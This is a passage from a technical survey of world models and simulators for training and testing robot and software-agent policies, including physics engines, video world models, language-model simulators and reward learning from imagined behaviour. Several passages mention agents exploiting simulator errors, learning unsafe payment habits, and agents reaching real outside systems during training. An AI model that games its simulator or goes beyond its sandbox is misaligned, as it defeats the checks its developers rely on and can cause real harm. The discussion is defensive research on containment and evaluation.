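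One response is to accept an inaccurate simulator and train the policy to cope with it. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, describe how designers randomly vary the simulated physics, add noise to the observations and give the robot unexpected pushes. Training this way can reduce performance. Suppose the two-path robot's designers know only that the risk of each edge step is either 1% or 15%, and use each figure in half of the simulated crossings. The edge path is then worth 0.636 on average, so the robot learns to take the inner path, worth 0.698. If the real risk is 1%, the robot has given up the edge path's value of 0.824.

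The alternative is to make the simulator more accurate with recorded data. According to Hwangbo and colleagues, most teams combine the two.

### Fitting a physics engine to recordings

A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move from the laws of mechanics. Engineers can fit its parameters θ, such as masses and friction, by minimising its prediction error on recorded steps:

error(θ) = Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − f_θ(sₜ, aₜ)‖²

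Here f_θ is the engine's prediction of the next state. This procedure, called system identification, needs little data because the equations already specify most of the behaviour. If a block sliding at 1 metre per second stops after 17 centimetres, its friction coefficient is about 0.3. The engine can then predict that the block will slide 68 centimetres from a speed of 2 metres per second, even without a recording at that speed. By contrast, the video models that Kang and colleagues tested made large errors at speeds outside their training data. But a single coefficient cannot describe a surface with a few sticky patches, however many recordings the engineers collect.

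Newer methods also fit the shape and appearance of a scene. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a two-to-five-minute video of a room and represents the room as a cloud of small coloured discs. Software adjusts each disc's position, tilt, size, colour and opacity until the rendered images match the video, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It then extracts solid surfaces from the discs, which a physics engine uses to calculate contacts. The simulator renders its images from the discs themselves. A separate generative model builds the movable objects from photographs. A new scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of human work and less than an hour in total.

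The physics in these scenes is less carefully fitted than the images. Contacts use the engine's default settings, and users can estimate the masses of objects themselves. But when Jain and colleagues combined real motion with simulated images, they found that the images were the main reason policies behaved differently in the simulator. They therefore retrain each policy briefly on about 350 demonstrations from 15 other simulated scenes before testing it. This makes the scores more accurate, but they are scores for a slightly altered copy of the policy.

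### Learning only what the engine gets wrong

Hwangbo and colleagues kept the physics engine and replaced one part of it. Their robot, ANYmal, has four legs and is about the size of a medium dog. Its rigid links move almost exactly as the equations predict, but its motors don't. Each of the 12 joints contains a spring, and several layers of hardware and software delay the commands. The team recorded the real robot and trained a network to predict the torque, or turning force, that each joint produces after a command. Each simulated step then has two parts:

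- Learned: recent commands and joint movements → torque
- Calculated: current state and torque → next state

The combined simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on a personal computer, and no policy took more than eleven hours to train. On the real robot, the first policy missed the commanded speed by 0.143 metres per second on average, compared with 0.231 for the best earlier controller, and used about 20% less power. At steady forward speeds, its error in average speed was 2.2%, only about one percentage point more than in the simulator. A second policy beat ANYmal's speed record by 25%, and a third learned to get up after a fall.

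This approach works when engineers know which part of the simulator is wrong and can record data from that part alone. Motors suit it well because a joint's torque depends on only a few signals. It would be harder to isolate what determines how a towel folds. Hwangbo and colleagues' policy also didn't use camera images, so their simulator didn't have to produce any.

### Learning the whole simulator from video

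A video model replaces both the physics engine and the renderer. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) argue that developers who use one don't have to build a digital copy of every object, such as a laptop or a pair of scissors, and can avoid months of work making the images look real. They also say the model can show soft objects and people.

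Video models don't guarantee that objects persist. In one generated video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Video models also usually produce only images, whereas a physics engine stores the position of every object and the force of every contact. A person or a second network therefore has to judge whether the robot succeeded.

| What the recordings determine | What the simulator preserves | What it loses | Away from the recorded path |
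|---|---|---|---|
| The engine's parameters and the look of the scene | Laws of motion, exact positions and forces | Whatever the equations omit | Motion still follows the laws, but images can break down |
| One faulty part of the engine | The same, plus the real behaviour of that part | Errors in all the other parts remain | The learned part can fail on unfamiliar inputs |
| Everything | Appearance, soft objects, people's behaviour | Guaranteed physical laws, exact positions and forces | The future may look plausible but be wrong |

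### When the policy leaves the recorded path

A policy in training takes actions that don't appear in the recordings. If the two-path robot has only ever crossed by the inner path, a learned model may never predict a fall. But a scan of the platform shows where it ends, so a physics engine using the scan simulates a fall when the robot's wheels go over the side. If the edge is crumbling, the engine is wrong too, because the scan records the edge's shape but not its strength.

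On roads, the more obvious problem is images. A reconstruction made from one drive contains only what the cameras saw from one lane. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars have never seen*, the driverless taxi company Waymo claims that reconstructions made with Gaussian splats break down visually when the simulated car leaves the recorded route. Waymo says its own generative model stays realistic and consistent.

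A simulator can produce consistent images and still predict the wrong behaviour. If the real car braked but the simulated one swerves, the model has to predict how the driver behind would react. The recording doesn't show that driver responding to a swerve, so developers can only check the prediction against similar events elsewhere or by staging the manoeuvre.

### DreamDojo: learning from human hands

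Robot recordings cover few places and mostly show experts doing a task correctly. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead started with 44,711 hours of first-person video of people, almost all of it crowdsourced. They estimate that this video covers about 2,000 times as many scenes as the most diverse public robot datasets. Their model, developed at Nvidia, builds on Cosmos-Predict2.5, the same pretrained video generator that WorldSample builds on.

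The videos don't come with robot commands, so the team trained a network to infer a substitute, called a latent action:

- Encoder: earlier frame, later frame → 32 numbers
- Decoder: earlier frame, 32 numbers → later frame

Thirty-two numbers can't describe a whole image, so the encoder has to encode mainly what changed, such as a hand moving to the left. Similar movements by people and robots get similar numbers. The world model learns to predict video from these numbers, called latent actions. To fit it to a particular robot, the team resets the layer that takes in actions and trains the whole model on that robot's recordings and real commands.

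Hafner and colleagues left open whether a model can learn from bodies unlike the one it will control. DreamDojo suggests it can, though the gain is modest. On a humanoid robot handling objects missing from its own recordings, the 2-billion-parameter version scored a PSNR of 21.1 decibels, compared with 20.6 for the video generator without the human videos, which is about 12% less squared error. Twelve volunteers, judging scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds, preferred its physics 62.5% of the time. The 14-billion-parameter version won 73.5% of its comparisons with the same generator.

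The original model produces 2.7 frames per second. Gao and colleagues trained a faster copy that needs 4 passes instead of 35 and reaches 10.8 frames per second on one data-centre processor. The copy was trained on frames it had generated itself, so it learned to continue from its own errors. Jim Fan of Nvidia calls the result "Simulation 2.0", and The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* repeats the company's figure of more than a minute of stable video. Stable video can still be inaccurate. In one-minute tests, the fast copy's PSNR was 13.1 decibels and the original's was 14.1, so both models' video had drifted far from the real video.

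Gao and colleagues also list weaknesses that matter for training. The model simulates uncommon actions such as slapping and fast waving poorly, and it generates only one camera view, while the best robot policies use several.

### The 3D World Simulator

Two generated videos of the same scene can show a cup in different places, because they aren't rendered from a shared 3D scene. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by predicting a 3D scene and rendering every view from it. Its 3D World Simulator turns images from several depth cameras into a cloud of coloured points, then compresses the cloud into a coarse grid of cells. A network predicts the next grid from earlier grids and the robot's action. A decoder turns that grid back into fine particles, which the program can render from any angle, including from a camera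 on the robot's wrist. The simulator also turns signals from touch sensors into particles, so they stay aligned with the surfaces the robot touches.

The network trains on its own predictions over K steps:

loss = (1/K) Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖²

Here ẑ is the predicted grid, z is the grid computed from the real recording, and γ gives later steps less weight. Unlike a network trained only on single steps, this one has to correct its own errors during training, and K grows as it improves. Over rollouts of 200 steps, its images had an average PSNR of 23.2 decibels, compared with 20.6 for the best of three video models. It runs at 50 frames per second on one consumer graphics card.

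Each task needed only about two hours of recordings, but the resulting simulator covers only that task. Wang and colleagues assume that everything outside a fixed workspace stands still or follows simple rules. They also warn that the simulated cloth in their online demo will look strange if users push the robot's arms to positions that aren't in the recordings.

### Reconstructed tasks at World Labs

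World Labs, a company known for generating 3D scenes, moved into robotics in July 2026 when the simulation company SceniX joined it. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a process that captures a real task, reconstructs it as a simulation and then varies the lighting, clutter, physics and camera positions. To check a reconstruction, the company's engineers run the same sequence of actions in the real setting and in the simulation, then compare the results. The method combines several modelling techniques, but it is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much of the physics is learned.

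The company says that it trained policies entirely in these simulations and that five of them, including one that plugs in cables, each ran on a real robot for an hour without help. That is encouraging for tasks with flexible cables, but it doesn't establish a low failure rate. If an attempt takes one minute, 60 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%. No one outside the company has confirmed the results. According to World Labs' *Research & Insights* page, the company has since released a new world model, Atlas, and announced that it is joining the chip maker AMD.

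### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its own simulator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. The company built it by adapting Google's Genie 3 to road traffic. It generates both camera images and lidar, the distance measurements that Waymo's cars make with lasers. Engineers can control it by changing what the car does, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing a scene in words. It can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

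Genie 3 is attractive for simulating rare events. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by then, but a fleet can cover that distance without meeting an elephant or a tornado. A model trained only on the company's recordings would have little basis for predicting either. Genie 3 learned from a much broader collection of video, which Waymo says lets the model simulate situations the fleet has never encountered.

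For the same reason, the company can't easily check the results. It has no lidar recording of an elephant on a road to compare with a generated one, and a car that reacts well to an unrealistic elephant may still react badly to a real one. The Decoder notes that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation, so Waymo's claims about realism remain untested. Long scenes need particular scrutiny because details drift even in the newer Genie 4.

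### Judging a simulator by the decisions it supports

Realistic images don't guarantee correct physics, as the earlier tests of video models showed, or movements that a robot can use. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences before they move* describes a survey of about a hundred papers. The survey cites a test that checks whether a robot could carry out the movement shown in a generated video. Many models with convincing images had success rates near zero.

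World Labs proposes a better standard. A simulator doesn't have to reproduce real success rates exactly, but it should lead developers to the same decisions as real tests would. It should rank policies correctly, and it should show them succeeding and failing in the same situations. Researchers usually measure the ranking with two numbers. If policy i has a real success rate Rᵢ and a simulated one Sᵢ, the Pearson correlation is:

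r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how much a wrong ranking matters:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × wrong(i, j)

The last factor is 1 if the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time in reality, and 50%, 30% and 35% of the time in a simulator. The simulator ranks the last two in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 5 points, so the MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or 0.033. The correlation is 0.91. Both numbers look good, although every simulated rate is 20 to 30 points too low. A developer could use this simulator to choose the best policy, but not to decide whether that policy is reliable enough to release.

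### Tests against real robots

Choromanski and colleagues made one of the larger comparisons, with more than 1,600 attempts on a real two-armed robot. They adapted Veo 2, Google's video generator, to predict four camera views from the robot's planned movements. They ran eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy in the model, on five tasks with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched the videos and marked each attempt as a success or failure.

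The model ranked the eight versions accurately in familiar scenes but underestimated their success rates. Each attempt lasted only eight seconds, and the model simulated contact with small objects poorly. With 80 attempts, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the real tests can't distinguish policies of similar quality.

The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, and built matching scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that toys in the background would lower performance the least and a new object to handle would lower it the most. The correlation between predicted and real results across these changes was 0.86. The videos also showed a reason for the failures. When told to pick up a pink brush, the robot reached for a more familiar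 banana.

Choromanski and colleagues looked for dangerous behaviour in the same way. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with a pair of scissors still in the way. The real robot made both mistakes when the team repeated the scenes with props. These tests confirmed the dangers found in simulation, but did not estimate how many the simulator missed.

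Gao and colleagues tested DreamDojo on a longer task, in which a robot packs fruit into a bag for about 80 seconds. They compared versions of one policy, saved at different points in its training, in 20 scenes. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.995, but the simulated rates were often higher because the model had trouble generating subtle failures. This optimism is worse for safety than Veo's pessimism, because it can lead people to approve bad policies rather than reject good ones.

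Simulators that combine scans with a physics engine have also done well. Jain and colleagues compared policies in six real scenes, with 20 real attempts per policy in each. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes building a simulation from a single real video, and covered seven tasks and five policy designs.

| Simulator | Real comparison | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolaRiS (scan and physics engine) | Six scenes | 0.90 on average | – |
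| SimFoundry (reconstruction from video) | Seven tasks | 0.91 on average | 0.018 |
| Veo (video model) | One policy, several kinds of change | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| DreamDojo (video model) | One task, versions of one policy | 0.995 | 0.003 |
| Ctrl-World (video model), run by Jain and colleagues | Same policies as PolaRiS | – | 0.22 |

The highest correlation in the table is not the strongest evidence. Policies saved during one training run can range from nearly useless to good, and even a rough simulator can rank those. High correlations also occur by chance more often when few policies are tested. With four policies, a worthless simulator would produce a correlation of 0.9 or more about 5% of the time. Jain and colleagues tested only a handful of policies, but their lowest correlation in any of the six scenes was 0.81, which is unlikely to be luck.

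PolaRiS also provides the only direct comparison here between a physics engine and a video model, and the physics engine did clearly better. The video model, the openly available Ctrl-World, often hallucinated when the robot touched an object. PolaRiS's own developers ran the comparison and tested only one video model, from 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones. Their tasks also used rigid objects, which suit a physics engine, and they acknowledge that it still has difficulty with soft objects and complex contacts.

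Hand-written physics alone doesn't explain why the engine did well. Jain and colleagues also tried Libero, a popular hand-built benchmark whose scenes don't copy real ones. Nearly all their policies scored between 90% and 95% there, although some worked well on the real robot and others badly. For rigid objects, the best-supported design so far is hand-written physics in a scene copied from reality. The case for video models is strongest where no good equations exist.

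### Training inside the simulator

World Labs tested policies for passing a cube between two robot arms. It ran each version 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in reality, and reports that the rankings agreed. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the simulated rate and 10 for the real one. If the simulator overestimates the success rate by 20 points, however, running more simulated attempts doesn't correct that error.

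A bias like this is more dangerous when a policy trains in the simulator, because the policy can learn to exploit it. The studies above mostly ranked policies that had learned from real recordings and had no chance to find the simulator's mistakes. A simulator can rank all of those policies correctly and still reward a new policy for exploiting an error that none of them exploited.

Some policies trained in simulators have nevertheless worked on real robots. For each of three tasks, Wang and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations in their 3D World Simulator and 100 in reality. Averaged over four kinds of policy, success rates were comparable whether the policies trained on the simulated or the real demonstrations. But these policies imitated demonstrations instead of searching for reward, so their training did little to encourage exploiting the simulator's errors. In *SimFoundry*, average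 real success rates were 17% higher when policies also trained on similar but not identical objects, 21% higher with similar scenes, and 40% higher with similar tasks. This variety makes it harder for a policy to depend on one faulty detail.

In DreamDojo's planning test, five versions of a policy each proposed an action, the model predicted the results, and a separate network chose the best. When the versions differed widely, this raised the success rate in ten fruit-packing scenes by 17% over the best single version. Choosing among five sensible proposals gives little opportunity to exploit the model's errors, but reinforcement learning may try millions of actions, so developers have to compare the model with reality again using the trained policy.

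## Language models as simulators of software and text environments

A simulator for robots has to reproduce images and forces, but many software agents only read and write text. A shopping agent, for example, reads a web page and issues a command such as "search" or "buy", and the website returns another page. A language model, which predicts how a text continues, can simulate the website by reading the interaction so far, including the agent's latest command, and writing the next page. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that software is nearly deterministic and reports many of its failures as error messages, so the main difficulty is predicting the state correctly rather than making it look realistic.

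### Predicting each response

The model writes an observation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time:

P(observation | history, action) = Π P(tokenᵢ | history, action, earlier tokens)

Designers can include a few recorded steps in the model's input as examples. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on recordings so that the real responses become more probable.

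Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tried both approaches in five environments. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, SciWorld a simulated science laboratory, TextWorld a set of text adventures and WebShop a simulated online shop. StableToolBench consists of single calls to software tools. They recorded GPT-4o acting in the first four environments, collecting 40,000 runs in each of the first three and 70,000 in WebShop. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing examples of tool calls. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on this data. A prediction counted as correct only if the whole text and the success signal matched the real ones.

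| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples | Fine-tuned 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% |

The top two scores, for ALFWorld and SciWorld, are less impressive than they look because those simulators received the full starting state, including the contents of closed cupboards. The TextWorld simulator did not receive this information, and its score is a lower bound on its accuracy because a correct prediction in different words counts as wrong.

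To test longer sequences, Li and colleagues let seven language-model agents act inside the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the original environment. The table gives average success rates with the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Environment | Acting directly | Inside the simulator | Simulated actions replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
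| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

Li and colleagues divide the last column by the first to get a consistency ratio, which is 67% for the shop, or 76% with the 8-billion model. The ratio compares the success rate of replayed plans, 20% to 23%, with the 30% that agents achieved when acting in the shop directly. Agents also succeeded less often inside the simulated shop, so its main fault was probably that it made shopping harder by inventing search results that didn't match the shop's products. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the GPT-4o agent's ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. They report this test for only one agent, and the "real" shop is itself a program, much simpler than a commercial website.

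The amount of data a simulator needs also depends on the environment. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 recorded runs in the three games and about 70,000 in the shop. For the tools, it was still rising at 160,000 examples.

The recordings also need to cover different kinds of behaviour. A SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a consistency ratio of 49% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose odd actions rarely appeared in the data. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents raised the ratio to 81%. A simulator used to train agents needs this variety because an untrained agent makes mistakes that a competent one would not.

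### Writing a program that serves as the simulator

A language model can instead write a program that calculates each response. For the two-path robot, the program needs little more than a rule that a step along the edge fails 5% of the time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that the language model writes the code and a separate simulator runs it. The program gives the same results every time, and people can inspect and test it.

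*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that writes a Python program from its own experience and revises it as it learns more. The program must fit the steps recorded so far, and it must be optimistic, which means that a planner using it can find a way to the reward. In grid worlds and task-planning problems, the agent needed fewer real steps than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model as they act. It could also adapt to a new environment by editing its code. But optimism leads an agent to try things, which is risky where mistakes do harm. If a robot had never recorded a fall from an edge, a program that treated the edge as safe would meet both conditions.

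Later systems find or use such programs differently. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a tree search to write and debug programs, with feedback from tests, and then plans with the finished program. *ProDVI* (2026) uses a program only before real training starts, to generate steps that pretrain part of the value network. Real experience can then correct some of the program's mistakes. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that repeatedly writing, repairing and running these programs can take a lot of computation.

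If the environment's source code is available, nobody has to reconstruct it. Zhang and colleagues' method writes a controller from that code, and in some tasks it needed no trial and error.

### Consistency against scope

A program that has the rules right makes no errors that could build up over a rollout. If a predictor is 99% accurate per step and its errors are independent, 82% of its 20-step rollouts would be free of errors. At 79% accuracy, which Li and colleagues reported for the shop, fewer than 1% would be. Plans in the shop succeeded more often than this suggests because many errors, such as a wrong word in a product description, don't affect the outcome.

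Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared the two designs in three small worlds with known rules, including a triage queue. The programs were exactly right in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, while a language model predicting each step completed none without an error. The comparison favours the programs because a language model had written them from a plain-language statement of the rules, and the researchers were testing their own framework. The result applies only where someone can write down the rules and describe the state as named variables, such as stock levels and prices. A predictor can also simulate text for which no rules exist, such as a customer's complaint or a news page.

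A program can pass its checks and still be wrong. Schwoebel and colleagues accept a program if it runs and keeps certain conditions true, such as a queue never having a negative length. When a weak model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none had every rule right.

A stricter check can also miss errors. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write programs for board games and revise them until they predicted every move in a sample of random games. In one game, a tiebreak rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without this rule could pass the check and be right about at least 98% of the states its planner visited. An agent planning with an equivalent program won 40.4% of its games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% for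 an agent that also had the true rules.

If each random game triggers a rule with probability p, the expected harm from a check with N games is:

harm = cost of the missing rule × (1 − p)ᴺ

Missing the tiebreak here does 9.1 percentage points of harm. A check with 40 random games misses it 36% of the time, so the expected harm is 3.3 points. A check with 200 games misses it 0.6% of the time. But the formula covers only the chance that the rule never appears in the sample. Even when the language models received examples of the tiebreak, they did not work out the rule. Adding the rule to the written description worked better than adding examples. WorldCoder shows that an agent can learn some rules from experience, but Aguilar Martín's result suggests that rare rules are much harder to learn.

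The choice of test games can matter more than their number. In another game, a program that tracked hidden information passed a check on 2,000 random games and then lost every game it played. Replacing just one of the 2,000 with a game played by a competent planner exposed the error. Developers could test a simulated mailbox the same way, with an agent that competently carries out a long task as well as one that clicks at random.

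The two designs can also be combined. *Agentic World Modeling* describes simulated websites in which ordinary web code stores the state and a language model writes the content. In a mailbox built this way, the code would ensure that deleted messages stayed deleted, and the language model would write replies from colleagues.

### Training agents on synthesised experience

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, trained agents in a simulator called DreamGym and tested them in the original environments. A fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters simulates the environment. Before it writes a response to the agent's action, it retrieves similar recorded steps and reasons about the action's likely effects. At the end of each attempt, it classifies the attempt as a success or failure.

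DreamGym also invents new tasks, as variations on those that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. It scores a task by the variance of the results over n attempts:

value = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Each result r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and r̄ is the average result. With 8 attempts, a task scores 0.25 if the agent succeeds 4 times, 0.11 if it succeeds once, and 0 if it always succeeds or always fails.

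Chen and colleagues used WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena. WebArena is a set of realistic websites that are slow to run and hard to reset. The table shows success rates averaged over three small language models. The reinforcement learning results are also averaged over two training methods, PPO and GRPO. The second column gives the number of real steps used to train the agent.

| Training | Real steps | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
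|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recordings | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the original environment | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
| DreamGym, then the original environment | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

In the shop, practice in the simulator was worth almost as much as 80,000 real steps. In the household game it fell about 6 points short and did slightly worse than imitation. The combination did best in all three environments, with one-sixteenth as many real steps as ordinary reinforcement learning. The WebArena scores almost doubled, but the agents still failed about seven times in eight. (The paper's text claims success rates above 30% there, but its detailed results for agents trained only in DreamGym range from 9.1% to 14.5%.)

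The count of zero does not include the recordings used to train the simulator, though the simulator may not need many. In the shop environment, agents trained in a simulator built from 10,000 recorded steps succeeded more than half the time.

Chen and colleagues argue that training doesn't need a perfectly realistic environment, as long as the experience is varied and actions have the right kinds of consequences. The reasoning step seems to matter for this. Without it, success fell from 63.9% to 55.8% in the shop and from 13.3% to 7.3% in WebArena, and another language model judging the responses found more invented facts in them.

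To compare synthetic and real experience, Li and colleagues trained agents to imitate 1,000 successful runs from either the simulator or the original environment. The two sets gave similar results in the laboratory game and the shop.

### Mistakes that reach nobody

The mistakes in live accounts that Yang warned of can be permanent. Chen and colleagues note that many websites have no reliable way to undo an action such as deleting an item. In a simulated mailbox, an email sent to the wrong person reaches no one, and the developers can restore deleted messages and start again. These risks also arise during training and testing, when AI agents reached real outside systems several times in 2026.

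A simulator can also help after training, by checking actions the agent can't undo. In WebShop, a purchase ends the attempt. Li and colleagues had agents simulate each purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks per attempt, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, while GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%. More checks did not always help. With up to 50, GPT-4-turbo's rate was 25.6%. The test measured whether agents bought the right product, and a wrong purchase is a much milder problem than a leaked document.

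### Accommodating simulators and invented tools

A simulator can let an action succeed that the real environment would reject. In TextWorld, two agents completed every game inside the simulator, but their actions worked only 69% and 76% of the time when replayed in the real environment. Both agents had succeeded at least 97% of the time when acting directly in the real environment, so the tasks weren't too hard for them. These agents had not trained in the simulator, which could have taught them to exploit such errors. Imitation learning is also at risk. Li and colleagues used their simulator to label which synthetic runs had succeeded, so an agent could learn to copy runs that would fail in the real environment.

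Simulated tools have a similar problem. The fine-tuned models reproduced only about 49% of tool replies exactly, although they scored about 79% on a measure of word overlap. Some mismatches are unavoidable, since no model can know today's price of a flight. Invented rules are more dangerous than invented prices, which an agent can learn to handle. If a simulated payment tool always asks for confirmation and the real one doesn't, the agent may learn to rely on that request and issue payments freely.

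Making a simulation realistic also doesn't confine the agent. A simulator that only returns text can't send an email, but the program running the agent may still be able to execute code or open network connections. Yang therefore calls for a realistic sandbox that also has safety guardrails. Developers have to block outside access separately, through the permissions of the computer on which the agent runs. If they add real data to make a simulation more accurate, as Li and colleagues did with search results, they can keep the simulation closed by using saved results rather than live queries, which would reconnect it to the outside world.

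## Learning what is dangerous from imagined behaviour

A robot that falls inside a world model comes to no harm, but it learns to avoid falling only if falls lower its reward. So far, that reward has mostly come from the environment or from a rule that the designers wrote. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed learning it from a person who watches imagined behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, has four steps:

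1. Train a dynamics model, which is a world model without rewards, on recordings.
2. Use it to generate hypothetical behaviour, and ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Train a reward model to predict the labels, and repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied.
4. Only then let the agent act in the real environment, planning with both models.

Learning from imagined behaviour addresses the safe exploration problem, because a person who already knows that driving off an edge is bad can point it out in an imagined drive.

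The reward model predicts a probability for each label, and the designers give each label a fixed reward:

R̂ = p(good) × R_good + p(neutral) × R_neutral + p(unsafe) × R_unsafe

In one task, the three rewards were 1, 0 and −10. A step with a 20% chance of being unsafe and an 80% chance of being neutral would therefore score −2.

### Choosing what to ask

Most random behaviour would waste the person's time, so ReQueST searches for four kinds that are more informative:

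- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees;
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which supplies examples of danger;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has already labelled.

The first search measures disagreement as the average KL divergence between each model's label probabilities pᵢ and the ensemble's mean p̄. If one model gives a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and another gives it 10%, the disagreement is 0.37. If both give it 50%, the disagreement is zero, even though both predictions are as uncertain as possible.

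Each search also takes realism into account. If J(τ) is one of the four scores for a behaviour τ, and p(τ) is its probability under the dynamics model, the program maximises:

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Setting λ to zero can produce a video that nobody can interpret. A high λ keeps the behaviour realistic but may rule out the unusual cases that a person most needs to see. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues got the best results when every imagined step had to follow the dynamics model. The lowest-reward queries mattered most in that game because ordinary driving rarely leaves the road.

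### Finding faults in the reward model

A deployed agent will look for behaviour with a high predicted reward. Running the same search in imagination first shows the person what the agent would aim for. If that behaviour is bad, the person's labels can correct the reward model before the agent acts on it.

Reddy and colleagues observed this in a simple navigation task, in which an agent moves across a square towards a goal and has to avoid a trap. The first demonstrations started in the lower left corner and moved up and right to the goal. The reward model trained on them wrongly rated continuing past the goal as good too, so the first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner. After those points were labelled neutral, later queries were in the goal itself.

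The finished reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels from real steps failed 75% of the time, because they had rarely come near the trap in training but started next to it in the test.

This is weak evidence about learned world models, though. The researchers wrote the dynamics by hand, and a program that knew the true reward simulated the person. Each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, so the search could include the trap in a query without finding a route there. When the test started from the same corner as training, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives.

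### Apples on a platform without walls

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried the method with real people and a more complex scene. Their "real" environment was a simulation built in a game engine. The agent sees a small first-person image and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. It moves on a platform with no walls, and falling off ends the run. The researchers used three sizes of platform, and the smaller ones leave less room for error.

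Twenty contractors each spent eight hours exploring the platform, with instructions to go everywhere and not fall off. They produced about 15,000 runs of up to 15 seconds each. The dynamics model learned to predict images up to 150 steps ahead, so that imagined videos would stay coherent long enough for a person to judge.

The feedback was more detailed than in the original method. Another contractor watched imagined clips of 50 frames and drew a curve, called a reward sketch, that gave each moment a value between −1 and 1. The value rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped straight to −1 when the agent came too close to the edge. The first 500 sketches covered random behaviour, and the next 200 covered clips that the program had optimised for the highest or lowest predicted reward. The sketching took 10 hours in total.

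The agent then used model predictive control. It compared 128 random sequences of 100 actions for each plan and made a new plan every 50 steps. The main baseline was R2D2, a model-free agent that received the true reward of 1 per apple and −1 per fall.

| Agent | Source of reward | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | Sketches | 2 | In training, only by contractors |
| ReQueST | Good, neutral and unsafe labels | Barely 1 | In training, only by contractors |
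| R2D2 | True reward | 3 | Over 900 in training, at best |
| Random actions | None | 1 | In about half of test runs |

ReQueST with sketches had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than R2D2. The agent took no real steps in training, so all of these falls were contractors' mistakes. R2D2 fell over 900 times even in its best case, so a 20-fold reduction still leaves at least 45 falls. Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent these falls, and expect more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. The trained agent made very few errors in the test.

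The simpler labels failed because only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, which gave the reward model almost nothing to learn from.

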